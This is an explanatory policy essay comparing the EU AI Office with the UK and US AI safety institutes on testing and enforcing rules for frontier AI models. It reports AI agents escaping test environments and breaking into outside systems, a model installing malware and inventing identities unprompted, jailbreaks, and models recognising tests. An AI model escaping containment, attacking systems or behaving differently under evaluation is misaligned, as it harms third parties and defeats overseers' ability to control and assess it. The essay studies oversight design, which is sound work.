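# Should the same body test AI models and enforce the rules on them?

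## What testing, advising and enforcing are, and how they can be arranged

Governments that oversee advanced AI need to be able to test models and enforce rules on the companies that build them. Testers run structured tests on a model and interpret the results to find out what it can do. Enforcers need legal powers to make a company change what it is doing, and lawyers who can defend the use of those powers in court. A government can give both jobs to one public body or split them, and so far governments have chosen differently.

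The European Union gives testing and enforcement to the same body, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission (the EU's executive). The Office supervises general-purpose AI models, defined as those that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable of these models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk". Since 2 August 2026 the Office has had the power to demand documents, test models, require corrections and fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

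The UK and the US separated testing from enforcement. Each set up an AI safety institute in November 2023, according to Iyer's *From Safety to Innovation* (2024). Such an institute is a state body that evaluates AI models and advises government but cannot issue binding orders. The British one is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has succeeded the American one. In both countries, sectoral regulators hold most of the binding powers, and each is responsible for one industry or kind of harm, such as finance, medicines or data protection. Many other governments set up institutes too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted eleven jurisdictions with an institute or an equivalent body, and no named institute in its sample held enforcement powers.

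The choice became a practical matter in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little human direction) had got out of their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Testers wanted to learn everything about those events, while enforcers might want to punish someone for them. Whether the same officials should do both depends first on what each job involves.

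### Five kinds of work

Evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do despite its safeguards. AISI tests all three. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, a measure of capability, rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. As a measure of safeguards, it gives the time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, which rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Tendencies are harder to quantify. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes a 2026 test in which Anthropic's Mythos model tried to install malicious software and made up false identities without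 any instruction to do so. Researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour.

Advice means telling someone what a finding implies and what they could do about it, with no penalty if they ignore it. AISI gives its findings to developers before release so they can strengthen their safeguards. It also informs ministers, though its public trends report contains no policy recommendations.

Supervision is continuing oversight of a company through inspection, questions and dialogue, whether or not a formal case follows. For example, in August 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, described "regular proactive supervisory engagement" with OpenAI and Anthropic in a statement that ITPro's *Reports* carried.

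An incident investigation establishes what happened in one event, why it happened and how to prevent a repeat. On 6 November 2026 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions of this kind about the summer's break-ins. It asked how many incidents there had been, which kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

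Enforcement is the use of legal power to order, restrict or fine a company. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. There is no formal case under the AI Act to cite, but in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the platform X under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, over sexualised images linked to X's Grok tool.

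### Where one kind of work turns into another

These activities are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. On 29 August 2026, for example, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Some of the questions concerned how developers secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models once they are on the market. A supervisor would routinely ask the same questions. But Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such a request as a preliminary investigative tool, and Article 91 of the Act supports that reading. The Commission makes these requests to assess compliance, and each one must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

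The rules on time limits show the overlap even more clearly. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission has five years from the day of the conduct to impose a fine. Any step it takes for the purpose of an investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a maximum of ten years in total (longer if a court case suspends the period). For conduct that ended in July 2026, the deadline is July 2031. A request for documents in July 2030 would move it to July 2035, and further requests could extend it to July 2036 at the latest. Steps that restart the period include requests for access to test a model and even an invitation to a "structured dialogue".

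Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists that the first actions are always requests for information and that investigations can follow, as ECO reported in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A few weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said that the Commission planned formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information", which could be true even if it was planning proceedings.

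Testing can also overlap with advising and enforcing. A tester who shows a developer a working jailbreak is in effect advising it on what to fix. If an enforcer receives the same result, it may become evidence that the developer failed in a duty. Article 92 of the AI Act covers both possibilities, since the AI Office may test a model to check compliance when documents have not settled the matter, or to investigate a systemic risk. The test might be identical in each case, but its purpose and who can use the result differ.

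### Three kinds of separation

People who want testing "separate" from enforcement can mean quite different things by it, and arguments about AI institutes often slide between them.

One meaning is separate organisations, with their own heads, budgets and legal mandates. AISI and the Information Commissioner's Office are separate in this sense.

Another arrangement is to have separate staff inside one organisation. The AI Office has an AI Safety unit, with over 40 of the Office's more than 140 staff according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It also has a Regulation and Compliance unit, which carries out investigations and administers sanctions, as TechRepublic's *What is the EU's AI Office?* explains. The units divide the work, but testing can still be part of enforcement. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists evaluations among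 the means of investigating possible infringements.

The third meaning concerns information. A use restriction bars officials from using information given for one purpose, such as learning about safety, for another, such as punishment. A clear example comes from American workplace safety, where employers can ask a state consultant to visit and point out hazards. *Relationship to enforcement*, a rule of the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), bars giving OSHA the employer's identity or the file of the visit for use in compliance work. There are exceptions, such as when an employer fails to eliminate an imminent danger. The consultant can then make a referral, which means passing a finding to a body that can act on it.

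None of these guarantees the others. A law could set up an independent testing institute but require it to send every result to the regulator immediately, which would leave a developer little reason to treat the two differently. A single agency could also employ both testers and investigators but forbid the investigators to open the testers' files. For a developer deciding what to disclose, the rule on sharing information probably matters more than whether testers and investigators work for the same organisation, although separation may make a rule against sharing easier to believe.

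### Five arrangements

These choices can be combined into a range of designs. The table shows five, each with a real example. Some examples come from outside AI, where testing, advising and enforcing have been kept separate for longer.

| Arrangement | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full merger | One body tests, advises and enforces, and its staff can use findings for any of these | The EU AI Office |
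| One body with internal walls | The same authority does both jobs, under separate managers | US states that run both workplace-safety consultation and inspection |
| Two bodies that share findings | A separate expert body passes what it learns to the enforcer | The EU's scientific panel and the AI Office |
| Two bodies with restricted sharing | The adviser keeps its files from the enforcer, apart from listed exceptions | State workplace-safety consultants and federal OSHA |
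| Private testers under a public regulator | Private firms assess models, and a public agency sets the conditions for the firms | California's law on independent verification organisations, SB 813 |

The scientific panel only partly fits its row. It is a group of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. It does pass information to another body, since it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model, and the Office may respond by testing that model. But the panel exists partly to support enforcement, so it differs from an independent institute with its own laboratory.

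California's version is looser still. The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate private auditors as "independent verification organizations" and how it will suspend them. Developers do not have to hire an auditor. If they do, they may pay it themselves, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency therefore regulates the auditors but gains no new power to give developers orders.

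Some proposals for private testing go further. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a US body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under a public regulator. Companies would submit models for review voluntarily at first, and later as a condition of releasing them in the US. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, accepted the general design but objected to industry funding for the standards. They compared evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies of the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the issuers they rated. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, drew on nine oversight regimes in various industries and proposed dividing the testing between public bodies and private firms. Public bodies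 would be directly involved in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to the model's internals, and private firms under public oversight would run more of the tests that use only inputs and outputs.

The UK does not fit neatly into any row. AISI is separate from the country's regulators, but no regulator has a general remit over the most capable models. AISI therefore has no regulator to refer many of its findings to, which makes rules about sharing them less important.

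### A hypothetical case

An invented case can help compare these designs. A developer plans to release a new model in two weeks. Its engineers discover from the logs of an internal test that the agent being tested left the test environment and entered an outside company's system. Nobody outside the developer knows this, and government testers are about to examine the model.

Testers investigating an incident want the logs, the exact version of the model involved, and a conversation with the engineers who noticed the problem. They also want the developer to give them access next time. How much that concern affects them depends on whether their access is voluntary, which a developer grants by agreement, or compelled, which the law obliges it to give. AISI relies on voluntary access, which can end. In a letter of September 2026, it reported, based on what Anthropic had told it, that nobody outside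 the US could use the company's Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

An enforcer instead asks when the developer found out about the problem, whom it told, and whether it had taken reasonable precautions. The answers have to hold up if the developer contests them. The enforcer may also want the release delayed until someone can explain what went wrong.

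The developer wants to keep its release date and fix the fault. Outside testers might spot a cause that its own engineers missed, so it has a reason for candor, meaning willingness to disclose faults that the authorities would not otherwise find. But anything it hands over could be used in a case against it. It may also not know how much there is to disclose. Virkkunen said that in the real incidents, companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing, and a developer that searches its logs for earlier break-ins may find more evidence against itself.

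The public wants a safe model, a warning to the company whose system the agent entered, and lessons that reach other developers before they repeat the mistake. It also wants somebody to answer for the harm, which may conflict with getting the developer to talk. In October 2026 the British government said it would look at reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She also objected that any duty to report might fall only on the victims, meaning the operators of essential services. In the invented case, the duty would then fall on a company that does not yet know the agent entered its system.

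## The EU AI Office: testing and enforcement in one body

Under the AI Act, any reference to the AI Office means the European Commission, so legally the same institution tests models and fines their developers. The Office's officials run the tests, write the questions and prepare the case, and the Commission adopts the decisions that bind companies. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) contrasts this with EU data protection law, where enforcement is split among 27 national authorities and has been slower as a result.

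### From first contact to a fine

Suppose the developer in the invented case, whose agent left its test environment two weeks before release, plans to offer its model in the EU. The Office would probably already know the company. A developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is building one of the most advanced models, and since August 2025 the Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with such developers about how they assess and reduce risks. The Office calls these talks "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, an FAQ answer published by the European Commission. It may use its formal powers if the talks are not sufficient.

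The first of those powers is the request for information under Article 91. The Commission can demand technical documents, summaries of training data, reports on a model and anything else it needs to judge compliance. Companies are legally required to answer, but they are not fined immediately if they don't. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can then send a second request, and a company that ignores that one risks a penalty.

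Legal commentators disagree about the maximum penalty. Mondaq gives 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, while Christoph gives 1% or €7.5 million. Mondaq is probably right, because Article 101 puts ignored requests under the same ceiling as the other breaches it lists. The lower figures match Article 99's penalty for AI system providers who mislead national authorities.

A case can also start outside the Office. Under Article 89, a business that builds a general-purpose model into its own product can complain that the model's developer has broken the Act. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has also launched a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. In the invented case, an engineer who had seen the logs could report the break-in before the company did.

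Under Article 92, the Office can test a model for compliance only after the developer's answers to its information requests have proved insufficient. It can test a model to investigate a systemic risk without requesting information first. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states but cannot veto the test.

The scientific panel has more influence over what the Office looks at. Article 92 names the panel's qualified alerts as a trigger for systemic-risk tests, although the Office can also run such a test without one. The European Commission may then appoint experts, including panel members, to run the test on its behalf. The same scientist could therefore help issue an alert about a model and later test it.

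The Commission can then request measures under Article 93, up to a recall of the model. It may first open a more formal "structured dialogue" with the developer, which the Act also allows before a request for access. If the developer offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation without a finding that they broke the law.

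In the last stage, the Commission can fine a developer under Article 101 for an intentional or negligent breach. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million ceiling applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to 15% of it. Christoph puts the ceiling for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

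### What the Office can demand to see

Article 2 of the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 lets the Commission decide how much access outside testers get to a model, which the developer can normally decide. The Commission can ask for ordinary access through an API, the interface that customers' software uses to send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. It can also ask for the source code, the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Testers may inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. Their access can include every level that the developer gives its own employees, and the regulation does not limit it to that.

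These terms matter because a tester with only API access sees how a model behaves under conditions the developer has set. If the model refuses a dangerous request, the cause might be its training or a separate filter that someone could remove. A tester with the weights can find out by running the model without the filter.

The decision requesting access must set out the technical means and a deadline, and it can specify minimum speeds. Speed matters because a test of an agent may need thousands of long runs, and a slow connection could ruin the test. Developers must also not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission must keep its demands appropriate to the test's objectives, so it could not justify demanding a model's weights if API access would be enough.

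The Commission can also make a developer switch off logging of the testers' activity, to the extent needed to keep the evaluation confidential and sound. A developer that could read the test questions could train its model to pass them, or work out what the Office suspects. It would learn something about the Office's suspicions anyway, because a request for access must give its purpose and reasons.

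Developers use logs to find out what their agents have done, so switching off the logs makes it harder for them to notice an escape. This risk became clearer in the summer of 2026, because the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic both began in test environments. If the Office tested a capable agent on the developer's own infrastructure with the logs off, its testers would have to watch for an escape themselves.

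The Office may not want to rely on developers' infrastructure for long. The Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which draws on the German technology outlet Heise.

### Stopping a release before a case begins

None of these steps would be quick enough if a developer were two weeks from release. The time allowed for answering preliminary findings alone exceeds two weeks. But under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market.

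The Commission has to meet two conditions. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. There must also be a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination, though nobody has yet proved one. In the invented case, logs showing that an agent had entered another company's system might satisfy the first condition. For the second, officials would have to name a duty the developer appeared to have broken, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Article 5(3) would not cover a dangerous model whose developer had done everything the Act requires.

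Having testers and enforcers in one body could save the most time here. A tester who found something alarming could brief the officials drafting the order the same day, without needing an agreement between agencies. The speed also increases the damage from a wrong result, because an order could block a developer's launch over a finding that later proved false. Article 5(3) sets no limit on how long an interim order can last.

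A developer might also challenge the Commission's power to issue an order blocking a release. The Commission based the regulation on two provisions of the Act, one about detailed arrangements for evaluations and the other about the procedure for fines. If the Commission ever issues such an order, a court could well have to decide whether those provisions authorize it.

### Who does the work

These powers are large for the number of people who would use them. A member of the European Parliament asked Virkkunen whether the EU had the expertise to enforce its rules on advanced models. She replied that most of the 40 or so people in the AI Safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Her answer, reported by Agence Europe, did not distinguish staff who run tests from those who read developers' documents. The Commission department that houses the Office also gets support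 from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had offered access to its Mythos model.

The Commission can add to this capacity by appointing outside experts for an evaluation. The implementing regulation lets it choose them through an open call, which may produce a standing list for later use, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts under the EU's ordinary procurement rules. The experts must be independent of the developers they examine, which may be hard to arrange because so many specialists in the field have worked for a developer. Christoph describes the pool of evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models as even smaller than the Office's own team.

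The Office also started with less money than its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the Office had €46.5 million, while AISI began with £100 million. At least two of the Office's staff had moved to AISI that year. AISI doesn't have to impose fines or defend cases in court, so comparing the budgets probably understates how thinly the Office has to spread its money.

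A report by the think tank Pour Demain, as Christoph summarises it, found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the present AI Safety unit, although some people in other units also work on these models. Transformer's article also gives a figure of 160, but that was for the whole Office, and Transformer thought it might be too small.

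The staff have many other duties. The Office supervises AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems it can also interview people and inspect premises, according to Mondaq. It checks whether developers respect copyright and publish summaries of their training data. The Office also promotes the industry it regulates. Soulier Avocats' *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* describes a unit whose job is to encourage the use of AI and the creation of "AI factories".

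It also organised the writing of the code of practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. The Office developed the code with "a wide range of stakeholders" (Farrell and Emborg, 2024, *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*) and published it in July 2025. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. Signing is voluntary, but in its guidelines the Commission promises signatories more trust and tells other developers to expect more requests for information.

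### What the Office has done since August 2026

The Office used its new powers within a month of gaining them, but so far it has used only the mildest, which is requesting information. It sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in their dealings with the Office. Mondaq's date of 29 August must be wrong, because Euractiv reported the requests on 26 August.

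One set of requests dealt with safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know, among other things, how much access developers give outside evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations. The other set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. The Commission at first declined to name the recipients. In October, Virkkunen said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

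Virkkunen then called a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October about the summer's break-ins, and its members contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to report every time a model had breached containment, not just the cases already in the news.

Press accounts differ on when the Commission first asked about the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the Commission had sent requests about them by mid-October, after the Office judged that the documents the companies had shared voluntarily were insufficient. Virkkunen described a general round of questions, which the companies had answered, followed by specific questions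 about the incidents, sent on 6 November. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92, no order and no fine. Its spokesperson said it had "only sent requests" to OpenAI and Anthropic, which rules out unannounced steps against those two companies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the planned proceedings to open in December or January. Bloomberg noted that a case could worsen relations with the US, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. The commissioners who decide would then weigh the testers' findings alongside other considerations.

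Any case would also have to settle whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and these agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers therefore dispute whether the Act applies. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they begin to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents attacked.

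Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument seems easier to defend because it depends on what the developer did rather than on where the agent ended up. It also fits Article 55, which, as KultureGeek notes, requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks that come from developing them. The Office cannot yet enforce the full rules on every model in use because, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, developers of models that went on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

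### What dialogue is worth when the same office can fine

Developers gain something by talking to the Office. Some providers did not receive the August requests because they had been in close dialogue with the Commission, Virkkunen told Euractiv. Some of the copyright requests went to companies that had not responded to informal approaches. Mätzler, who dealt with the Office on developers' behalf before August, found its approach "very cooperative". A company that wants to avoid formal demands therefore has good reason to talk to the Office and answer its questions, but much less reason to volunteer a fault that nobody has noticed.

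The rules offer little protection to a developer that does volunteer information. The implementing regulation protects business secrets from disclosure, but it does not stop officials from using what they learn in a dialogue in a later case. Article 8 restricts the use of documents from the Commission's file, but the restriction applies to the developer's side, whose lawyers and experts may use them only for that case and related ones. Under the same article, the confidentiality rules do not stop the Commission from using information it needs to prove an infringement. In the invented case, if the company spoke frankly with the Office's testers about the escaped agent, the Office's investigators could learn when the company knew about it.

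It is hard to tell how much this has discouraged developers so far. Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists in Lisbon that, after a year of dialogues, the Commission still lacked an overall picture of the summer's incidents and had learned of some from the press. She also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed the incident reports the Act requires. Some of the gaps might exist because companies feared a fine, or because, as she also said, they did not always know what their agents had done. The companies first disclosed the break-ins in July, before the Office could fine anyone, so those disclosures are weak evidence of how open developers will be now that it can.

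The power to fine could also make dialogue more useful. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers. The early cases led to no fines in their first year, but he argues that platforms began to take their duties more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. He gives no measurements of this change, and the Commission team behind those cases was larger and had years of experience in competition law. He also warns that if the first structured dialogues on AI end in vague assurances, developers will conclude that the Office does not want a confrontation.

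Binding commitments are probably the best thing the Office can offer a developer with something to admit, since they can end a case without a fine. They also give the developer a reason to admit everything, because Article 6 of the implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen a closed case if it later finds that it relied on incomplete or misleading information. A developer that settled over one escaped agent without disclosing two others could face the original case again.

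## The UK and US institutes: testing without the power to enforce

Unlike the AI Office, the British and American institutes cannot fine a developer or delay a model's launch. The British institute, AISI, is part of central government and has no statutory powers of its own. The American one, CAISI, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards and does not regulate companies. Both institutes can test unreleased models only because developers agree.

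### How AISI tests a model

Testing starts with an agreement between the institute and the developer. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a September 2026 letter that the institute had "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Microsoft signed an agreement with AISI in May 2026, similar to one it had just signed with CAISI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

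The developer then gives the AI Security Institute (AISI) access. The institute's website lists early access to leading models and "privileged access to their development approaches". Testers who know how a company trained a model and which filters it added can aim their tests at the likely weak points.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives neither the terms of access nor the date on which Anthropic supplied the model. AISI probably had it before the launch, because ITPro described a refusal by Anthropic in September as the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release testing.

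The testers began with "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. Each challenge tests a specific skill. Real attacks combine many skills, so the testers also put the model into simulated company networks and told it to attack them. One of these simulations has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, though it failed in most attempts.

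The result depends partly on how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) the testers allow. AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt, and the model was still improving as it approached that limit. A higher limit would probably have produced a more alarming result. In a second simulation, which involved the computers that run industrial equipment, the model got stuck in the ordinary office network and never reached the industrial part, so AISI drew no conclusion about whether it could attack such equipment.

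AISI also said its simulations were easier than real networks because they had no human defenders or defensive software and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Another difficulty is that a model might recognise a test and behave differently, which would make good behaviour during an evaluation weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards. AISI has researchers working on this, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

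AISI then gives feedback to the developer, but its feedback on Mythos Preview is not public. The published account contains no recommendations to Anthropic and no view on whether the company should have released the model. AISI instead advises organisations that might be attacked to install security updates, restrict access to their systems and keep comprehensive logs.

Some of this secrecy is easy to justify, because a working method for getting round a model's safeguards could help criminals if AISI published it before the developer had a fix. But readers also can't tell whether AISI asked for changes that Anthropic refused to make. Developers publish some outside testing themselves, but they decide what to include. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the company's own report on the model's capabilities and risks, has a section on external testing.

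In the invented case, AISI might discover through its own tests that the agent tends to escape. It could warn the developer and tell ministers, but it could not demand the logs of the earlier break-in.

### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI also works through agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 partnerships with it to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover joint research and tests before and after release.

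Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where officials could compare a model's answers about weapons with secret information.

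The stated purposes include "driving voluntary product improvements" and giving the government a clear understanding of what AI can do. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that developers had not released. Outsiders have no practical way to judge the tests of unreleased models because they cannot use the models or repeat the tests.

CAISI's position is less secure than this activity suggests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick designated it as the industry's main government contact for testing, and a later secretary could change that. Tom's Hardware reported in May that members of Congress had drafted bills to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, but none had passed.

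The removal of a new director that spring showed how exposed the institute is to politics. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost the job after four days. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of a Washington Post report, White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had given up his Anthropic shares to take the post. Officials may have been genuinely concerned about conflicts of interest, but a tester who can lose his job this easily may hesitate to publish an unwelcome result.

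### What the White House changed in 2026

In early May, press reports suggested that the White House might make testing before release compulsory. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had prompted the idea. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June did not make such testing compulsory.

The order required agencies to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "other trusted partners". It explicitly rules out using the framework to create compulsory licences, permits or advance approval, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The administration completed the framework over the summer, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

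A second order followed on 29 September, together with an industry accord. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice-president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The administration's position seems to have moved a little since. In October its new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to the Reuters report *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). A duty to report incidents would not give CAISI a right to test models.

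Some members of Congress want a government agency to have that right, though not necessarily CAISI. A bill that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would require developers to give their most capable models to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, before release. The NSA would have 30 days to test a model, which could be extended by another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argued that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews.

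The bill's chances are hard to judge. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Incoming committee chairs promise to investigate AI companies, but it is unclear what form the effort on AI will take (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### Money and staff

AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year, confirming press reports, and more than 100 technical staff, over twice the size of the AI Office's whole AI Safety unit. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing equipment, which is useful because a single attempt at a test can use 100 million tokens.

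Press reports also give a figure of £240 million for 2025, which Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, lists alongside the annual £66 million. The £240 million equals about three and a half years of funding at the annual rate, so it is probably a multi-year settlement and not an additional sum.

Professional Security's *Budget comments* reported that the government's October 2026 Budget added £120 million. If that were spread over three years, for example, AISI's annual budget would rise to just over £100 million.

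The figure of $10 million a year for CAISI is less certain, because it comes from the same opinion column and no official figure supports it. It may also understate CAISI's resources, since evaluators from other agencies take part in its tests. A body with a budget that size would still depend heavily on help from those agencies and from developers.

### What voluntary access depends on

At first, AISI had trouble getting developers to cooperate. At the UK's AI summit in November 2023, leading companies backed government testing of new models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had still not given AISI pre-release access. Relations improved during 2024, and by the end of the year AISI and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

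In September 2026, access also turned out to depend on the US government. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access, although it had given access to American testers. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised this in Parliament. Prime Minister Andy Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep the country safe, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. A government spokesperson said AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, the week before.

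Three weeks later, both companies launched new models. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked the companies to withhold the models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The evidence for this request is what officials told reporters, including a British official who confirmed it to Bloomberg, whose story appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond.

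A senior official told Politico that the US government wanted to review the models and secure American systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the Americans must have finished with GPT-6 Astra before AISI's early test of it. The request resembles the June order, which lets the US government see a model before "other trusted partners" do. If officials counted Britain as one of those partners, they may simply have been applying their own framework.

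The June framework is voluntary, but the companies had reasons to comply. Business Standard reports that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its models' restrictions on autonomous weapons. A company in that position would take a considerable risk by ignoring a White House request in order to please a British testing body.

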